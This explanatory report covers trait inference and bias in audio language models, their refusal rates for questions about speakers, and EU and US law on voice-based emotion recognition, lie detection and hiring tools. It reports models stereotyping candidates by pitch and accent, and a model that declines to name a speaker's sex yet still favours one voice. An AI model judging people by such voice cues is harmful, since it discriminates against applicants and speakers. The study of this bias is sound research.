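Models that were better at recognising a speaker's sex also tended to stereotype more, as expected, since a model that can't distinguish men from women can't treat them differently on that basis. The researchers point out that developers compete on tests that reward recognising a speaker's sex, which may encourage that ability.

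The researchers tested whether voice adds to the bias already present in text by replacing each recording with a transcript that began with a man's or a woman's first name. Gemini Pro's log odds ratio for jobs fell from 0.63 to 0.23. Voices produced more stereotyping than names in nearly every model, with GPT-4o Audio an exception. This may simply be because a voice is a stronger signal than a name.

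Pitch accounts for much of the effect. The researchers sorted the clips into eight groups by pitch. Gemini Pro chose the stereotypically female job for 49.9 per cent of the lowest voices and 68.2 per cent of the highest. They then artificially lowered the highest voices to match the lowest and repeated the test with adjectives. The model chose the female adjective 47.1 per cent of the time, almost the same as for naturally low voices (46.6 per cent). This is good evidence that pitch causes the difference, and it suggests that the model could treat a man with a high voice partly as it treats women.

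### Choosing between two candidates

The bias can be much stronger when a model is asked to choose between people. In VoxSafeBench, two voices read the same account of their qualifications, and the model was asked, for example, which speaker was better suited to be a chief architect. A fair answer was to treat them as equal or decline to choose. VoxSafeBench also reversed the order of the voices, in case the model preferred the first one.

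Gemini-3-Pro stayed neutral on questions of competence 53 per cent of the time when the English script stated each candidate's sex or background, but only 4 per cent of the time when only the voice differed. Its choices also followed stereotypes. The share of answers that agreed with a stereotype was 52 percentage points higher than the share that went against it for jobs held mostly by women, and 11 points higher for jobs held mostly by men.

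Accent also affected judgements, and the size of the effect depended on the language of the question. Gemini-3-Flash leaned towards the non-native accent by 15 points when asked in English which of two speakers was more likely to be a criminal, and by 63 points when asked in Chinese about the same recordings. Gemini-3-Pro judged calm voices more competent than emotional ones when asked in English (+36), but emotional voices more competent when asked in Chinese (−41). If the model had detected real competence in the voices, its answer would not have depended on the language of the question.

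Part of this bias arises because the question did not offer a neutral answer. When the researchers added one, models stayed neutral 14.3 per cent of the time on average, up from 2.8 per cent, and the average lean towards stereotypes fell from 14.5 to 8.9 points. An employer could reduce the bias further by having software assess candidates one at a time instead of asking it who sounds better.

Models can also disregard a voice when it should change their reply. The same researchers had a child's voice ask how to use a power drill, where a sensible reply would tell the child to find an adult. Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90 per cent of the time when asked directly, but took it into account in only 0.5 per cent of its replies to such requests. Gemini-3-Pro took the voice into account in 39.5 per cent of its replies, and in 85 per cent when the researchers added in writing that the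 speaker was a child.

Holtermann and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans, and 43.6 per cent said they would avoid a voice system that inferred attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43 per cent) than among daily users (8 per cent).

### What developers tell models to refuse

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for an earlier model, distinguishes two kinds of inference about speakers. Ungrounded inferences are those that nobody could make from the audio alone. OpenAI's examples include race, occupation, religious beliefs, personality, intelligence, gender identity and criminal history. Sensitive trait attribution covers things a listener could plausibly tell from the audio, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse ungrounded inferences and hedge its answers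 about sensitive traits, so the model should refuse to say how intelligent someone is but may say that they sound British. OpenAI also had testers probe the model for ungrounded inferences before release.

The evidence supports the rule against inferring personality and intelligence, since the sound of a voice reveals little about either. Other traits are harder to classify. A model can recognise a speaker's sex from the voice very accurately, but gender identity may not match how a person sounds. An accent indicates where someone probably learned to speak, but not their citizenship. Neither category's examples include emotion, health or honesty, though users are likely to ask about all three.

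In practice, the refusals depended heavily on the attribute and the wording. *The Model Hears You* (2025) describes a test with 43 synthetic voices in which GPT-4o was asked, in three plain ways, for the gender of a student accused of breaking a dress code and the gender of a keen rock climber. The model refused every time. It was less consistent in the two larger tests, where it refused at these rates:

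| Question about | HearSay | VoxSafeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100% | 92% |
| Income | 94% | 98% |
| Education | 65% | 21% |
| Sex | 63% | – |
| Accent | 54% | – |
| Social class | 49% | 17% |
| Age | 26% | – |
| Health | 20% | 11% |

Income, education and social class are closely related, and OpenAI counts socioeconomic status as an ungrounded inference. Yet in VoxSafeBench, GPT-4o Audio refused nearly every question about income and answered most of those about class. In HearSay it refused more than half of the questions about accent, which OpenAI meant it to answer cautiously. HearSay's prompt asked for a forensic profile, which may have led the model to refuse more often, and the paper's appendix lists a smaller version of the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o Audio before VoxSafeBench's follow-up tests, so these rates may not apply to its newer models.

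Other developers' models refused much less often. In VoxSafeBench, Gemini-3-Flash refused 2.5 per cent of the questions, Gemini-3-Pro 4.3 per cent and Qwen3-Omni 0.3 per cent. Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61 per cent of the income questions in HearSay but only 1.6 per cent of those about sex. The newer Gemini models refused 3 per cent or fewer of the income questions in VoxSafeBench. This drop may be due to the different prompt rather than a change in Google's approach.

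A company that builds a product on one of these models can add its own instruction against inferring personal details. When Wang, Lin and colleagues told six models to respect users' privacy and avoid speculating about sensitive attributes, the average refusal rate rose from 28 to almost 100 per cent for income and from 5 to 58 per cent for education, but stayed at 0.9 per cent for sex. Someone trying to profile a speaker will leave this instruction out, and can download an open model that rarely refuses.

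Speakers have few ways to protect themselves from voice profiling. When Wang, Yang and colleagues covered recordings with noise made from speech sounds, their profiling system's average score fell from 86.7 to 46.2. But the noise also makes the speech hard for people to understand, so although it might hinder an eavesdropper, it would be no use in a phone call or a job interview.

### Refusing to name a trait and still using it

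A model that refuses to state a speaker's trait can still be influenced by that trait in other answers. GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to tell Holtermann and colleagues whether a speaker was a man or a woman. But in VoxSafeBench, it chose one of two equally competent English-speaking candidates over the other about 79 per cent of the time when only their voices differed. Its choices showed almost no consistent lean towards stereotypes, unlike those of the Gemini models. Its training to refuse may explain this, but one model is too few to tell.

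Checking refusal rates is therefore not enough. A company that uses an audio model to advise customers or assess applicants would need to run the same words through it in different voices and compare the results, as in the VIBE study. It would also need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt, since both affect the answers.

The full title of *The Model Hears You* calls on developers to consider a stricter approach, the principle of least privilege. This computer security rule gives a program only the access its task requires. A system that books appointments or scores the content of interview answers needs the words but not the voice, so the company could send the language model a transcript instead of the audio. The model then can't react to the speaker's pitch, though speech recognisers make more mistakes with some accents than others. The company would also have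 to remove names, because Gemini Pro still stereotyped speakers when given only a transcript and a first name.

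## Laws on inferring emotion, traits and honesty from voices

A company's legal right to use voice software does not necessarily depend on whether the software works or has been tested. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers most inferences from voices. The United States has no equivalent, so speakers there rely on lie-detector, privacy and discrimination laws, most of which are older than the software.

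### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which includes measurements of vocal pitch and tone.

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, defines biometric data more narrowly, as only data that allow or confirm a person's identification. Software that listens for anger doesn't need to identify the speaker. In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that many emotion recognition systems would escape the rules if the narrower definition applied. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses the broader definition, although an introductory clause of the Act ties the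 term to the GDPR. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also interpret "emotion" broadly. They warn vendors against avoiding the rules by calling an emotion an attitude, so software that detects an "angry attitude" in a voice is still recognising emotion. Detecting a raised voice or a whisper does not count by itself, but inferring anger from loudness does. Pain and fatigue fall outside the definition because they are physical states.

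### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban, which the European Parliament called for in 2023. The Act's introductory clauses justify the ban on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and does not generalise well across people and situations, and that workers and students have little power to object to it.

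The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat call-centre software that tracks employees' emotions from their voices as banned, but not software that tracks customers' emotions. The distinction exists because customers depend less on the company, not because the software is better at reading them. Since both voices are on the same call, the company has to make sure that the program does not analyse the agent's voice.

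The ban also covers recruitment and probation, so an employer may not score applicants' enthusiasm from their tone of voice. The law is less clear on other scores.

The ban concerns emotions, so it probably does not cover a score for a lasting personality trait, such as extraversion, computed from tone of voice. Yet there is less evidence that personality can be read from the voice than that arousal can, and employers may not infer arousal. A vendor could still break the law if its program worked out personality by first estimating how cheerful or anxious the applicant sounded.

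A "confidence" score is more likely to be illegal. Confidence is not among the Act's examples of emotions, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* counts anxiety as an emotion, and a program that marks applicants down for a trembling voice is in effect scoring anxiety. The vendor might argue that the score describes how applicants sound to listeners, not what they feel. That distinction is scientifically sound, but it is a weak defence if detecting an angry attitude is enough to count as emotion recognition.

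This ban does not cover inferring sentiment from a transcript, because written text is not biometric data. The transcript is also a better guide than the voice to whether someone is speaking positively. An employer who sends the audio to an audio language model cannot rely on this exclusion as easily, because the model's answer may depend on the voice.

The ban does not cover fatigue, so an airline may use software that detects tiredness in pilots' voices. Whether it covers stress is less clear. According to Wolters Kluwer, the 2025 guidelines do not allow general monitoring of workers' stress under the medical and safety exceptions, which suggests that the Commission considers stress an emotion. The 2026 draft, however, places software that monitors police officers' stress for health and safety reasons outside the ban. The two positions are compatible if the safety exception applies only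 to dangerous jobs. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing fraud, and the medical exception does not cover general screening for burnout or depression.

The definition of an emotion recognition system mentions intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. On a literal reading, software that predicts from employees' voices whether they are about to resign could therefore be legal. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unsettled whether the ban covers intentions, while the Dutch data protection authority interprets it as covering them.

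### High-risk uses

Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban is "high-risk", which means it is allowed but subject to certain duties. This includes the call centre's analysis of its customers. Most hiring software is also high-risk, whether or not it uses the voice. The Commission's draft gives the example of a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them to decide who gets an interview. A transcript-based scorer like HireVue's would also be high-risk. These hiring systems are high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

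AI lie detectors for police and border agencies are also high-risk, and the Commission names voice stress analysis among them. One of its examples is software that analyses a visa applicant's voice during an interview and indicates to the officer whether the answers are true. The Commission does not consider such tools illegal merely because they mistake stress or cultural habits for deception. However, a separate ban on certain predictions of offending may make it illegal to predict from someone's speech that they intend to commit a crime.

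These categories leave gaps. In the Commission's view, software that transcribes a police interview and marks where the suspect's pitch rose or speech slowed is not a lie detector if it draws no conclusion about truthfulness. The officer can then use the marks to judge whether the suspect is lying, and nobody would have to measure how often those judgments were right, even though pitch is a very weak sign of lying. The Act also applies only to AI, so it might not cover an older device that draws a chart for an examiner to interpret.

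The duties on high-risk systems come closer to requiring valid inferences. Vendors must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, and tell buyers how accurate their systems are. They must also record their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, so a vendor that trained a program on listeners' impressions should have to acknowledge that those impressions are not the speakers' feelings. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and does not specify what vendors must compare their scores with. A vendor might therefore comply by reporting how well its scores matched its own raters' scores, without reporting how well they predicted performance at work. Vendors of hiring software also assess their own compliance.

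### Dates, notice and enforcement

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, police, border and emotion recognition systems. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to unfinished technical standards.

Even then, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will cover systems already on the market by that date only if someone substantially modifies them, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cooley adds that a vendor may keep selling an older model if its design does not materially change. In 2029, an employer could therefore buy an interview scorer that had never met the high-risk requirements, because the vendor first sold it in 2027.

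The duty to inform people was not postponed, so since 2 August 2026 anyone who uses emotion recognition professionally has had to tell the people exposed to it by the time the exposure begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to live calls and to recordings analysed later. The duty also covers software that uses biometric data to sort people into categories such as age or gender, so it probably covers a program that labels speakers as introverts or extraverts.

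The notice does not have to explain why the company is using the software, although data protection law may require that. Police may be exempt if the law permits them to use the software without telling people. Giving notice does not make an illegal use legal.

National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

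In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints under the GDPR. The bank had used software to analyse emotions in recorded customer service calls, and the authority ordered it to stop. The authority treated customers and employees separately, because employees are subordinate to the bank and less able to object. It did not classify the voice data as biometric, so the case does not clarify the AI Act's disputed definition of biometric data.

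### American lie-detector laws

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from asking job applicants or staff to take a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers, the Psychological Stress Evaluator and similar devices used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. The limited exemptions for security firms, drug companies and employers investigating thefts allow only polygraphs, so voice stress tests remain illegal in these cases.

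The Act does not apply to government employers, so American police forces and California's prison department could use the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer to screen recruits when a private company could not.

States have their own laws. California prohibits using voice stress patterns to judge whether someone is telling the truth without that person's written consent, but exempts police officers. Massachusetts bars employers from requiring or administering lie detector tests, which it defines to include devices and written tests whose results are used to assess a person's honesty. Job application forms there must include a notice of the prohibition.

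In *Baker v. CVS Health*, job applicant Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS under the Massachusetts law over a recorded HireVue interview that included questions about integrity. He alleged that software analysed the recording and scored him on qualities including integrity, which made the interview a lie detector test, and that CVS had not provided the required notice.

In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. At that stage courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that an interview score is a lie detector test or that the software worked as Baker described. The parties reportedly settled later that year, which left both questions unresolved.

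The argument is stronger for an "integrity" score, which is an opinion on a person's honesty. The Massachusetts definition does not require the software to label any particular answer a lie. A score for extraversion or problem solving would be much harder to bring under that definition. The federal definition is narrower, because it would cover interview software only if a court decided that the software resembles a polygraph or voice stress analyser.

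### Biometric and interview laws

The best-known American law on biometric data is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect a face scan or a voiceprint, and lets people sue for $1,000 or $5,000. Job applicants have sued HireVue under the act, alleging that the company scanned their faces, and in February 2024 a federal judge allowed most of their claims to proceed.

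The law is less useful against tone analysis, because a voiceprint is usually understood as a pattern that can identify a speaker, and a program that measures only loudness and pauses may never create one. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a judge let a claim about an automated drive-through proceed partly because the system allegedly extracted features that could identify customers. Even when the law applies, it requires consent but not accuracy, so a company with signed consent could legally collect a voiceprint and use it to make inaccurate predictions.

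Illinois also has a law on AI analysis of video interviews. Employers must tell applicants that they use AI, explain in general terms how it works and which characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. The law does not require employers to offer another kind of interview to applicants who refuse. Because it covers video interviews, it may not apply to telephone interviews scored on tone of voice.

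New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, using a calculation similar to the adverse impact ratio. The audit does not cover disability or accent. The law also does not require evidence that the scores predict job performance, so a program that scored applicants at random would do well in the audit because it would show little difference between groups.

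### Discrimination law

The Americans with Disabilities Act comes closest of these laws to requiring that inferences be valid. If a hiring test tends to screen out disabled people, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employers must also give tests in a way that measures the intended skill rather than an applicant's impaired hearing or speech, unless the test is meant to measure speech. This provision was written to prevent results such as a stammer lowering an applicant's interview score for a job that involves little talking.

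The Act also forbids medical examinations before a job offer. If a program could infer depression or Parkinson's disease from an applicant's voice, using it in an interview might be illegal no matter how accurate it was. The complaint against Intuit and HireVue relies partly on disability law.

Federal law on race, sex and national origin works similarly. If applicants show that a test rejects one group disproportionately (a "disparate impact"), the employer has to show that the test is job-related. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give these cases low priority, but applicants can still bring them. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, specifically state that software analysing tone of voice may discriminate against applicants, including disabled ones.

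These rules require evidence only after someone shows a difference between groups, so a personality score that is equally inaccurate for everyone may never trigger them.

| Law | Main requirement | Must anyone show that the inference is valid? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban at work and in education | Do not infer emotions from biometric data, with medical and safety exceptions | No, accuracy is not a defence |
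| EU high-risk rules | Manage risks, document the data and accuracy, provide human oversight | In part, from December 2027 |
| EU duty to inform | Tell people about emotion recognition | No |
| US federal lie-detector law | Most private employers may not use voice stress tests | No, accuracy is not a defence |
| Illinois biometric law | Give notice and obtain written consent | No |
| New York City hiring law | Publish a yearly bias audit | No |
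| US disability and discrimination law | Do not screen out protected groups without justification | Yes, if the test has that effect |

Consumer protection law can also require sellers to have evidence for their claims. The US Federal Trade Commission treats advertising claims as deceptive if the seller has no reasonable basis for them. In 2024 it acted against IntelliVision, alleging that the company had no evidence for its advertised claim that its face recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The same principle would apply to a vendor that advertised a voice test as 90 per cent accurate. It protects speakers only indirectly, since a vendor that made modest claims could still sell an invalid test.

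### Whether to ban these inferences or require evidence

One argument for a ban is that emotion software would be hard to test at work. Checking whether a program correctly identifies employees' feelings requires employees to report those feelings honestly, and someone who resents a manager has good reason not to. Vendors would probably use listeners' ratings instead, which can differ widely from what speakers say they feel. Software could then meet a legal requirement for evidence without accurately identifying what employees feel.

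Consent does little to solve this, because an applicant who refuses may not get the job. People may also object to accurate programs, because they may reasonably want to keep their feelings from their employer, and a program that read those feelings correctly would be more intrusive than one that guessed. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on using AI to infer emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research.

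The ban the EU adopted is narrower, and its own reasoning makes it harder to defend. If unreliable software and unequal power justify protecting employees, they also justify protecting asylum seekers and criminal suspects, who have more to lose and less freedom to leave. The state may have a stronger interest in catching criminals than an employer has in monitoring moods. That would be a good reason to allow a lie detector that worked, but voice stress devices have mostly failed independent tests.

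Bans also depend on how an inference is classified. EU law bars employers from inferring anger from tone of voice, but it may let them infer conscientiousness, for which the evidence is worse. A rule requiring evidence that the inference works would cover both. It could also allow uses that pass testing, such as telling a company which of its recorded calls sound angry to most listeners.

Another argument against bans is that human interviewers judge voices too, and nobody audits them. People would still make these judgements without the software, as the museum visitors who rated students' pitches showed. But one interviewer's prejudice affects only the applicants that person meets, while a program repeats its errors for every employer that buys it. Software is therefore more dangerous when it is wrong, but it is also easier to test.

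A rule that required adequate evidence would demand more than the EU's high-risk duties do. A vendor would have to show that its score predicts the outcome the buyer cares about, for new speakers in the setting where the buyer will use it, and that including the sound of the voice improves predictions over the transcript alone. It would also have to report accuracy for people with different accents and disabilities. Such a rule would effectively ban lie detection at borders for now, because nobody can establish which travellers lied. In hiring, there would be a modest case for scoring transcripts and almost none for scoring tone of voice.

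Such a rule would be expensive and slow to follow. Testing a system on enough deaf applicants or speakers of a minority dialect takes time, and the vendor may replace the underlying model before the study ends. Regulators would also have to decide how large a correlation is good enough, and whether a vendor may choose the people whose ratings serve as the standard. If it may, the tests would mostly measure whether software can imitate people's impressions of a voice, which it already does fairly well.
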